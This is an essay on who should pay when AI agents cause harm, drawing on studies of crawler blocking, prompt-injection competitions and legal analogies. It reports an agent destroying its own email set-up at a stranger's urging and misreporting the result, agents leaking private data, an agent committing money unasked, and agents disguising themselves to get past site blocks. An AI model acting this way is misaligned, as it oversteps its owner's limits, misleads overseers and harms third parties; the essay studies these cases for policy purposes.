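About 13% of the 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Such rules seem more common among popular sites. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites had rules for GPTBot by July 2025.

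Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay out completely, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. This may be because reputable publishers have articles that AI companies may pay to license, while misinformation sites may want chatbots to repeat their claims. A chatbot that obeys robots.txt could therefore rely more on bad sources, which would harm its users.

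The owner of a small site may not be able to use robots.txt. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. After reading an explanation, 75% of those artists said they would probably use it. The researchers also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites, most of them on a handful of hosting services. Of the main services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file, and none of the artists had done so. Squarespace offered a single button that asked AI crawlers to stay away, and 17% of its artists had switched it on. A small shop that rents its website may have the same problem, like a tenant farmer whose landlord decides whether to build a fence.

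### Which programs obey

Liu and colleagues also set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, and monitored them for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without the researchers prompting them. Seven complied with the file, while ByteDance's crawler read it and crawled the sites anyway. Programs acting for users complied much less often. The researchers triggered visits by 23 crawlers that outside companies ran for apps inside ChatGPT. Only one read the file correctly and complied, and 20 never read it.

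ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it in November 2024. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its commitment that the fetcher would do so, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). OpenAI now says that because a user starts these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own fetchers, but Anthropic says its fetcher obeys robots.txt.

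OpenAI's argument is somewhat convincing, since a person shopping in a browser doesn't have to check robots.txt either. It is less convincing for the shop with the 400 orders, because hardly anyone would have entered them all by hand.

In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had asked them to avoid. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that named it. TollBit sells licensing and bot monitoring, so it gains if publishers stop trusting robots.txt. It also counts every such visit as a bypass, even if the fetcher's operator never promised to obey the request. The figures are still good evidence that a published request won't reliably stop a program acting for a user.

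### Blocks and logins

A website can block a program by refusing to send it the page. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the top 10,000 sites blocked two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. Chen, Chen and Karray ran a more careful test in October 2026, described in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). They requested each page at almost the same time under the name of an ordinary Chrome browser and under other names, changing only the name. The table shows how many sites refused each name while accepting Chrome.

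| Name the program gave | Top 10,000 sites | Less popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl | 25% to 28% | 20% to 22% |
| Fetchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity | 18% to 21% | 8% to 11% |
| Google's search crawler | 22% | 10% |
| An unknown research bot | 6% | 4% |

The researchers had sent these requests themselves, under false names. Chen and colleagues then asked Anthropic's real fetcher to load 180 pages that had blocked a program using its name, and it received 77% of them. Sites can recognise the real fetcher because its requests come from internet addresses that Anthropic publishes. Most of these blocks were therefore keeping out impostors rather than the agent itself.

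Blocking by name also fails against a program that gives a false name. When the researchers' program identified itself as Chrome instead of an AI crawler or fetcher, 61% of the refusals disappeared. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that many browser agents run on ordinary browser software, so they send the same name as a human visitor. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced pages to the chatbots that used them and found that some, including Grok, got pages through visitors identified as Chrome or Safari. Puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human don't reliably stop browser agents either.

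A login wall shows a page only to people who have signed in. It keeps out anonymous crawlers and lets a shop identify which customer is responsible for an order. It does little to keep out an agent working inside a customer's account, as Amazon found with Perplexity. A shop that requires an account may also lose buyers who don't want the trouble of opening one.

Chen and colleagues left out login and cart pages, so their results don't show how many shops cap orders. That defence would have helped the shop that lost $12,000.

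### What blocking costs

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, offers a button that blocks AI bots, even on its free plan. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites that Liu and colleagues could classify in October 2024, 5.7% had turned it on. Since September 2026, Cloudflare has also blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with ads, but only for newly added domains.

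The larger harm to a site may be the loss of visitors. PPC Land reports a study from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that used robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The decline also appeared in data on human browsing, so fewer bot visits don't fully explain it. A shop might lose more or less than a newspaper, since people use the two differently.

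Some shops' websites already block AI agents. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 18.9%. The figure was 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. These merchants were publicly named clients of two payment companies, so they may not be typical. Some may have wanted to block agents and others may have left their security software on its default settings, but both may be refusing programs sent by paying customers.

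Leaving a site open costs money too. ChatGPT's requests to a website run by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, rose by 4,000% within a year. Ermert reports in *Technical measures against the onslaught of AI crawlers* that the growth in crawling forced the organisation to change its infrastructure. A fence-out rule would leave such costs with the website even if every agent did exactly what its user wanted.

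### Six agents and twenty researchers

Most evidence on deployers' safeguards comes from experiments in which people try to make agents fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat and files. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own cloud computer, where it could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

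One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually wiped its whole local email set-up, after asking the researcher instead of its owner for confirmation. It reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server. The owner then had to reinstall everything.

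In another test, a researcher with no authority over Ash claimed to be in a hurry and got it to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the contents of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a request for a Social Security number in its owner's email but then forwarded the full message, which included the number along with bank and medical details. The researchers had planted this information for the test.

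The agents also refused some harmful requests, such as one to help forge an email. Shapira and colleagues documented at least ten significant security breaches but didn't try to estimate how often agents fail. Twenty experts trying to make agents fail will find far more failures than ordinary users would. The agents had unusually broad permissions and buggy software, and the researchers describe the system as an early prototype.

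Much of the harm fell on the agents' own owners. A fence-in rule wouldn't compensate Ash's owner for a wiped email set-up, just as it wouldn't compensate a rancher for corn eaten by his own cow. The people whose messages Ash disclosed are better examples of third parties. They couldn't have prevented the disclosure with any defence of their own, because they had no control over the mailbox.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

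An agent can also do harm by following instructions that someone has hidden in a web page. A shopping agent might open a page of product reviews that contains an order to send the user's address to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to trick 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and the attack met a test of concealment. The competition included coding and other tasks as well as computer use, so the rates aren't for web pages alone. How a developer trained its model affected the success rate more than how capable the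 model was.

Even a 0.5% success rate could be a serious problem if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times against the most resistant model would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Other tests found much higher attack success rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites rates above 60% in tests where agents used several tools, and 50% to 80% for coding agents. Some of these tests are older, and they used different attacks, tasks and definitions of success. A deployer could truthfully advertise a rate of 0.5% while a victim's lawyer truthfully cited 80%, so a court would have to examine how each test worked.

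None of these rates measures how often agents encounter such instructions in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues cite two scans that found tens of thousands of web pages with instructions for AI readers. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models in those tests mostly ignored them. Deployers' other ways of containing agents are imperfect too, so some accidents would still have to be paid for under a fence-in rule even if every deployer were careful.

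### Could a statute define a lawful fence for the web?

A legislature could define a set of defences that entitles a website's owner to compensation, as a lawful fence did for a farmer on open range.

One possible standard would require a site's owner to publish a refusal and enforce it. Fewer than 3% of the sites in Chen and colleagues' survey did both. While 7% used robots.txt to refuse a fetcher, 62% of those sites served the page anyway. Most of the sites that did block fetchers had never said so in robots.txt, so an honest deployer would not have found a rule there to obey.

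Better formats for publishing the rules are being developed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes Cloudflare's version of robots.txt, which states separate preferences for search, AI input and training. An IETF group is working on a shared vocabulary for preferences about AI training and related uses, according to CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards*. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents to obtain consent and pay for access.

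A refusal that covers reading doesn't limit how many orders an agent may place, so a standard for shops would also need a cap on orders. It would be hard to pick one number, because 400 bread rolls is a normal order for a bakery, while 400 sofas would be a disaster for a furniture shop. A statute could set three strands of barbed wire as the standard for fences because cows are all roughly the same size. A law for shops might instead let each one publish its own limit, and protect the shop if its software enforced that limit against customers who gave their real names.

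The standard shouldn't require a small shop to stop agents in disguise, since even Amazon struggled to do that. Open-range law held ranchers liable for deliberately driving cattle onto unfenced land, and a statute could similarly make deployers liable whenever they disguised an agent to get past a refusal. For this to work, honest agents would need a reliable way to identify themselves. Another IETF group is developing one, called Web Bot Auth, in which programs cryptographically sign their requests so that websites can check who runs them. The group was still drafting its standards in early 2026, according to *IETF Web Bot Auth*.

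Someone would have to inspect these defences. Checking a published refusal is easy, and Chen and colleagues' software can test the top 10,000 sites in about two hours on one computer. But the result depends partly on where the inspector connects from. When the researchers used a home internet connection instead of a university's, refusal rates fell by three to four percentage points. An inspector could check a cap on orders only by placing test orders or looking at the shop's records.

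About half of the popular sites in the survey use Cloudflare or its competitor Akamai. These companies could certify their customers' defences, but they also sell those defences, whereas the fence viewers who judged farmers' fences had no stake in the result.

The standard would also go out of date quickly. A 2024 statute could reasonably have accepted robots.txt as a fence against ChatGPT-User, which obeyed it in tests that November. Thirteen months later, OpenAI withdrew its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. By contrast, California's specification for wire fences lasted about seventy years. A legislature would probably have to let an agency update the technical details for the web every year or so.

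### Objections from defenders of the open web

Some advocates of public access to information think that giving these signals legal force would be a serious mistake. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026), the digital-rights group EFF argues that binding preferences and cryptographic identification would let website operators veto lawful uses of public pages. Journalists, archivists and people who build accessibility tools collect pages automatically. So do price-comparison services, which a shop might block to avoid competition. If sites admit only approved programs, they can also charge for approval, and researchers and small companies may not be able to pay. EFF accepts that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline, but doesn't think this justifies closing the web.

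Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, objects that robots.txt files often don't reflect what a site's owner wants. Kahle (2025) explains in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* that a technician may add a refusal to solve a temporary problem and never remove it. He once found a refusal on a Library of Congress site of public-domain material. It wasn't the library's policy, but a deputy librarian couldn't get it removed. He also worries about large platforms, which write one robots.txt file for everything their users post. The artists who couldn't edit their own files are an example of this problem.

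The high share of sites that serve fetchers they have officially refused fits Kahle's point about outdated files, although some owners may be relying on fetchers to obey. A statute requiring owners to renew their refusals each year would reduce the number of outdated ones, but small shops could forget to renew theirs.

These objections are strongest against a law that makes it illegal to read a public page after a refusal. A digital version of the lawful fence could be much narrower. On open range, a lawful fence entitled the farmer to compensation for trampled corn but didn't make it a crime to look at the field. If the digital version compensated only for measurable losses, such as cancelled orders or a crashed server, an archive that copied pages slowly would face little risk of liability. EFF's objection to identification is harder to answer, because once sites can check who runs every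 program, they can use the same system to exclude critics and competitors, regardless of the liability rules.

### The missing cost figures

To decide which side can prevent harm more cheaply, a legislature would need to know how much each spends to prevent a dollar of harm. None of these studies measured that. They counted refusals, visits that broke a website's rules, and successful attacks, which are easier to observe than losses.

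A count of blocked visits can be misleading because it includes visits that would have made the shop money. Suppose a shop blocks 1,000 visits by agents in a month. Ten would have led to cancelled orders that cost the shop $30 each, and 200 would have led to ordinary sales with a profit of $5 each. The block saved the shop $300 but lost it $1,000 in profit, so the shop is $700 worse off even if the blocking software was free.

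Attack success rates also leave out how often agents meet malicious instructions, how much harm results and how much safeguards cost. Suppose a deployer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and meet a malicious instruction once in every 100,000 tasks, or 100 times. Cutting the rate at which they obey from 8.5% to 0.5% would prevent eight incidents a year. If the improvement cost $1 million a year, it would be worthwhile only if the average incident did more than $125,000 of harm. The two percentages come from the competition, but the other numbers are invented because no study here measured them.

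Payment companies may be best placed to fill this gap because they can see refunds and disputed charges across thousands of shops. They could compare losses at similar shops with and without caps on agents' orders. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues designed merchant records with fields for payment companies' data on how purchases turned out, but those fields are still empty.

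## Legal scholars' comparisons with dogs, wild animals, employees and products

Without figures on what precautions cost, lawyers have mostly reasoned about AI agents by analogy. They compare an agent to a tiger, a dog, an employee, a contractor or a product, but few compare it to cattle. Each comparison points to an existing legal rule. The table applies those rules to the small shop that lost $12,000 on 400 cancelled orders, assuming that a court would compensate a purely financial loss.

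| Treat the agent as | Who probably pays | What the shop must prove | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiger | The household, as its keeper | Agents of this kind are dangerous | Choosing safer kinds of agent |
| A dog | The household, as its keeper | The household knew this agent had a dangerous habit | Fixing known faults, but not looking for new ones |
| An employee | The household, as its employer | The agent was doing the household's shopping, and a careful person wouldn't have ordered like that | Limiting and supervising the agent |
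| A contractor | The deployer | The deployer let the agent make large commitments unchecked | Spending caps, confirmations and records |
| A product | Whoever built the agent | The agent was defective | Safer design |

Under a pure fence-in rule, the shop would have to prove only that the agent caused the loss.

### Tigers and dogs

Anyone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if it seemed tame and its cage was strong. Under the traditional English and American rule, a dog's keeper is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. Lawyers sometimes say that every dog gets one free bite, although many American states now make owners pay for the first bite too.

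The Animals Act 1971, which covers England and Wales, contains a version of both rules. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and is likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. For any other species, the keeper is strictly liable if the harm was likely, or likely to be severe, because of a characteristic the keeper knew about. The characteristic must be unusual in the species, or normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.

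Joshua Krook suggests adapting this Act to AI in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. The user would be the keeper, strictly liable if they lost control of an agent they knew was dangerous. Krook's examples include agents without safeguards and open-source models not tested for misbehaviour. Requiring knowledge of the danger mixes the Act's two rules, because a tiger's keeper is liable even without knowing anything about that tiger's temper.

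An ordinary shopping agent from a well-known company is hardly comparable to a wild animal, so the shop would have to show that the household knew about the fault in the agent. Krook accepts that a user may have no warning if an agent's failures are random and sporadic.

Suppose a shopping agent goes badly wrong once in 50,000 orders. A household that places 200 orders a year would wait 250 years, on average, for its first failure, while a deployer with 5 million such customers would have 20,000 failures a year to learn from. The dog rule is therefore nearly useless against households but could work quite well against deployers, so the user is a poor choice of keeper for this kind of accident. Copies of an agent with the same settings are also likely to share a fault, so a failure in one home is evidence of a risk in every home, whereas one dog's bad habit is little evidence about other dogs.

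English judges have also weakened the need for a warning. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several frightened horses broke out of a properly fenced field and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held their keepers liable, by three votes to two, even though the horses were not unusual, because bolting is normal for horses in a panic. A court could similarly reason that agents often go wrong when they read garbled data, and hold a household liable if it knew this about agents in general. If courts applied this reasoning broadly, most accidents would lead to liability, and the dog rule would come close to a fence-in rule.

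In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, explains how he and two colleagues compare AI agents to members of the dog family. They grade an agent by how dangerous it is and how domesticated it is, meaning how closely it is tied to someone who controls it. A pitbull is dangerous but has an owner, while a fox has no owner but can do only modest harm. Access to money makes an agent more dangerous, so the household's shopping agent is probably nearer a pitbull than a Pomeranian. These grades could help a legislature decide which agents need strict rules, but they don't help the shop decide whom to sue, because they don't determine who counts as the owner.

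It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is wild, because one that seems to have no owner may have an owner nobody has found yet. Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes what appears to be the same incident, but says the agent had an operator who had let it write and publish blog posts without review.

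### Employees and contractors

Employers pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause on the job, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Lior (2020) would apply it to AI in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. Because the AI has no money of its own, the human it works for would pay, and the victim would not have to prove that this person was careless. Lior argues that the human in control is also best placed to prevent accidents, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI.

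Lior considers this strict liability, and it is strict for the employer. But under ordinary employment law, the employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong. A court would therefore have to ask whether a careful human shopper would have placed 400 orders based on a garbled price feed. That question is easy to answer here, but it would be harder for tasks that no human does in the same way.

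Lior also argues that the rival comparisons all reduce to this one, because there is always a human in control of the dog or the product who has to pay. That is true but incomplete, because the law still has to decide which human pays, and the answer differs among the comparisons in the table.

Yao reaches nearly the opposite result for the household from the same area of law. If you tell a roofer to fix your roof and leave the method to him, he is an independent contractor, and you generally aren't liable for harm his methods cause. Yao thinks the same is usually true of someone who gives an agent a broad goal. The legal test is how much control you have over how the work is done. Most households have very little control over how an agent shops, so on that test Yao's comparison fits them better than Lior's.

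Contractor law fits an AI agent less well because the agent, unlike a careless roofer, can't be sued. Yao therefore places liability on the company that gave the agent powerful tools without limiting their use. This may be a sensible policy, since that company can add the limits, but it doesn't follow from contractor law.

Yao's main example resembles the shop's case. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

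Yao would have a court divide responsibility by examining the agent's log to work out who planned the harmful step. The court would check whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was risky enough to need the user's confirmation. Heyneman wanted to get into Davos and the sponsorship was a way in, so Yao treats the sponsorship as the agent's bad choice of method. The deployer or developer may be liable for allowing such a commitment without a cap or confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments, he would share the blame.

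An agent might instead take up an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons a delivery to run a private errand. Lawyers call the errand a frolic, and the employer isn't liable for it. Under Yao's comparison, the AI agent's developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

The agent was still trying to do its shopping, though badly, when it placed the 400 orders, so the shop would probably claim against the deployer. The shop would need the log to win, and the deployer probably controls it. Yao would let a court assume the facts least favorable to the deployer if the log were missing or incomplete, which would remove the deployer's incentive to keep poor records.

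Other scholars use agency law, which governs people who act for others, mainly to identify what could go wrong with AI agents. Kolt compares these agents to hired people who know more than their employers and can't be watched all the time. The usual remedies, such as monitoring and well-designed pay, may not work on software that acts very fast and for reasons people can't interpret.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and propose preventing many of them with software. One way is through an API, a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. If the shop took agents' orders only through an API, it could refuse the eleventh order in an hour. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users, and to have agents explain themselves so that users can stop or correct mistakes. They cite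 a newspaper columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

A message to the household before the agent placed 400 orders would probably have helped the shop more than any lawsuit. But an agent that clicks through the shop's ordinary web pages doesn't need the API, and a household may approve a message without reading it, so somebody still has to pay for the losses when these measures fail.

### Products and their defects

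American law treats manufacturing defects and design defects differently. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bicycle frame, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, a test much closer to negligence. If every copy of the shopping agent would have reacted to the garbled prices in the same way, the agent probably has no manufacturing defect in the usual sense. The shop would have to argue that the design was defective, perhaps by pointing to a rival agent that asks for confirmation before an unusual order.

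Herbosch argues that this distinction doesn't fit AI neatly and that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The shop could then win without proposing a better design. It would still have to show that the data were inadequate and caused the error, and it would probably need the developer's records to do so.

Developers may reply that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Herbosch thinks that the general type of output is usually foreseeable for existing systems, even when the particular output is not. That seems right in the shop's case, because anyone who builds a shopping agent can predict that it will sometimes order too much, even if nobody could have predicted that this price feed would break on that day. Yao accepts that such reasoning can show that a developer owed some care. But it doesn't establish how a court should divide the blame between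 the developer and the user.

### Developer, deployer or user

When cattle grazed on someone else's land, whoever possessed the animals was generally liable. This worked because one person usually looked after the herd and could shut the gate. But the developer, the deployer and the household each have some control over the shopping agent, and any of them might have prevented the 400 orders.

Running an AI agent is the closest equivalent to possessing an animal. For a commercial service, the possessor would be the deployer, which can change the agent's permissions, compare failures across customers and switch the agent off. A household that runs free software such as OpenClaw on its own computer would itself be the possessor. But if possession depended on whose machine ran the agent, a deployer could escape liability by moving part of its service onto customers' machines, much as Perplexity's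 design helped it against Amazon. A safer test would be who can still change or stop the agent, wherever it runs.

Under Herbosch's proposal, someone harmed by an agent they never chose to deal with could claim against both its developer and its deployer, meaning whoever chose to rely on it. In the shop's case, the deployer would be the household. Herbosch describes strict liability as necessary for both in one passage, but the final framework exempts the deployer from it and judges the deployer by what it knew. The more the developer had told the household about the agent's weaknesses, the more care the household would owe. This gives developers a good reason to explain those weaknesses, though they might also give households excessive warnings to shift the blame.

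Herbosch adds that developers shouldn't always bear the full cost of harm, because some of the benefits of AI go to people who never pay for it. Better drug research, for example, may help future patients. Insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost. The argument is much weaker for AI agents that buy groceries, because most of the benefit goes to the household and the companies that serve it.

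Once a court has decided how much each party is to blame, it has to decide whom the shop can collect from. Suppose it assigns 50% of the blame to the deployer, 30% to the developer and 20% to the household. If each owes only its own share and the developer is a foreign company that the shop can't reach, the shop gets $8,400. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect all $12,000 from the deployer, which then has to recover $6,000 from the other two.

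Joint and several liability suits victims who don't know what happened inside the agent. Companies can then settle their shares by contract, as Shasta County's landowners and ranchers did, but a household has little power to negotiate. A deployer's terms of service could require the user to reimburse it for every claim, and few users would read them. A legislature that wants deployers to take precautions may have to restrict such terms.

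### Identifying an agent that can copy itself

A brand identifies a cow's owner because the cow stays a single animal and carries the mark on its hide. An AI agent is harder to trace this way because it can copy itself, pass work to other companies' agents and disappear when the job is done.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

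The householder needs what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a reliable link between each action and a responsible human. They also want thick identity, which means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They compare this to the law on violent employees. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law must be able to punish the employee as well as let victims sue Wal-Mart.

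Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AI in charge would have a secret digital key and could issue limited passes to other AIs, such as one for purchases up to $100. A public registry would record the owners and let a shop's software check almost instantly that a pass was genuine and covered the purchase. Whatever an AI did with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's act.

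This works even if the agent is copied. The signature on an order identifies the A-corp responsible for it, so nobody needs to know whether one agent or seventeen placed the 400 orders. The passes would need careful limits, though. If each order were for $80, all 400 would be within a limit of $100 per purchase. A limit of $1,000 on the total would stop the agent after twelve orders and cut the shop's loss from $12,000 to $360, but someone, perhaps the A-corp's bank, would have to keep a running total across all the copies.

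Under this proposal, the shop would know whom to sue but might still lose most of its money, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. If the household had put $500 into its A-corp, the shop could normally collect no more than $500. A court could make the owner pay more if the owner had left the A-corp badly underfunded, used it for fraud or been personally negligent. Arbel and colleagues are also open to wider liability if experience supports it.

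Thick identity is the more speculative part. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect those in charge of an A-corp to avoid lawsuits that would drain these resources, and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues support this with an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change.

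That suggests agents can respond to penalties they know about, but the shopping agent made a mistake rather than weighing a fine against a gain. Penalizing the agent could still lead to better checks on its work, but so could penalizing the household or the deployer. Bankruptcy also removes a bad A-corp only after it has harmed people. Krook adds that under any scheme that punishes agents through their identifiers, a user can open a new account and start again. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage this.

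Lawmakers could adopt thin identity without the rest. The shop needs a signature it can trace to someone who can pay, and that doesn't have to be a company run by AIs. The main obstacle is getting users to adopt it, because being traceable exposes them to claims. Shops could refuse unsigned orders, but a pedestrian can't check an AI-driven car's credentials before it hits them. For reasons like these, Arbel and colleagues expect the law will eventually have to require registration.

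### What the shop should have done

Lior argues that victims can't do anything to protect themselves from a harmful AI. Herbosch argues more narrowly that a patient or a cyclist can't avoid an AI system they don't know is there. This is convincing for the cyclist, but not for an online shop, which can expect agents to visit and can cap orders without knowing which customers use agents.

Under the rival comparisons, courts may still reduce damages when the victim provoked the dog or misused the product. But they decide this after the accident, so the shop couldn't know beforehand whether having no cap would reduce its claim by a tenth or by half. Under a lawful-fence statute, a farmer knew in advance what fence to build and what legal right it would give him.

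Some newer proposals give websites a role. Weinstock suggests that a bank could block any agent from its site that lacks the equivalent of a dog collar naming its owner, and that a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Arbel and colleagues would go further and require businesses to check agents' credentials, perhaps with shared liability for those that don't. Such liability would be harsher than open range in one respect, because a shop that skipped the check could face claims from other people, while a farmer without a fence risked only his own corn.

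The Animals Act's provisions on straying livestock include a rule about fences, which Krook's proposal doesn't use. Whoever possesses the livestock is strictly liable for damage to the land the animals stray onto and to property on it. The landowner isn't at fault merely because a fence would have prevented the damage, but a claim can fail if someone with an interest in the land broke a duty to fence. An AI version that also covered financial loss would give the shop its full $12,000 even without a cap on orders, while the dog rule from the same Act would probably give it nothing.

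Fence law has no rule for who counts as an AI agent's owner, so a legislature would have to take one from one of the other comparisons, perhaps by making the deployer pay first. It would still have to decide whether a shop with no cap on orders should recover all, part or none of its loss.

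## Losses that a fence rule cannot make good

Most deployers could pay the shop its $12,000. But an agent could do damage worth hundreds of times its deployer's assets, and a rule that makes the deployer pay would then compensate the victims for very little of their loss. Straying cattle seldom caused this problem, because a herd could eat only a limited amount of corn and the farmer could seize the animals as security.

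### Deployers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Suppose a deployer with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. A $100,000 precaution would halve that chance, cutting society's expected loss from $5 million to $2.5 million. But the deployer can't lose more than $2 million, so spending the $100,000 would reduce its own expected loss by only $10,000, from $20,000 to $10,000.

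Strict liability doesn't change this calculation. A negligence rule works slightly better, because a deployer that takes the precaution may owe nothing and so save the whole $20,000, but that saving is still far too small.

One response is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) explains that it has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to buy cover for debts it will never have to pay. With full cover, the deployer would pay a fair premium of $5 million a year, or $2.5 million with the precaution, so it would take the precaution. If the agent didn't earn enough to pay that premium, the deployer would have to shut it down, which would be the right result for an agent that does more harm than good.

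Even partial cover can help. The precaution would cut the fair premium for a $25 million policy from $250,000 to $125,000, which is enough to justify spending $100,000 on it. The victims would still collect only about 5% of their loss. If the precaution cost $1 million, the deployer wouldn't pay for it unless the policy covered about $200 million, even though it would still be well worth the price to society.

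This assumes that the insurer can tell careful deployers from careless ones. If it charges them the same, an insured deployer gains almost nothing by being careful. Economists call this moral hazard, and Yao warns that insurance alone risks it unless liability depends on precautions such as checking that an agent's limits work. Some evidence from pollution suggests that the general approach can succeed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* cites studies that found strong signs of the judgment-proof problem there, and others in which compulsory insurance improved results.

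Another reply is to let victims claim against the developer, which usually has far more money. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS. At present, developers' contracts shift losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that had paid OpenAI $60,000 in that period and owed victims $500 million could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI.

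That limit shouldn't bind a third party, who never agreed to it, but the third party still needs a legal ground for suing the developer. If a legislature supplied one, developers might refuse to serve small deployers or charge them more. That would be partly good, since a developer that charged risky deployers more would act like an insurer, but with a much better view of the agents than ordinary insurers have.

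### Punitive damages for near misses

Some losses are too large even for developers to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm could be so great that nobody could enforce an award of compensation. He supports compulsory insurance but also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award them when a smaller accident, one the defendant can pay for, shows that the defendant was running an uninsurable risk.

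*Your AI Breaks It?*, by Weil, gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill. Compensation for their injuries might be modest. But a system that would do this might do much worse with more power, and the developer should pay for having taken that risk.

Suppose a developer releases a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion, and the developer would pay almost none of it. If the release will also cause about ten smaller accidents, punitive damages of $100 million for each would make the developer pay the full $1 billion.

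In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil would have jurors settle the 1 in 10,000 figure by asking what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time. One expert might tell them 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 10 million, and each award would be $100 million under the first estimate but $100,000 under the second. That spread is a serious problem, but ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is probably worse.

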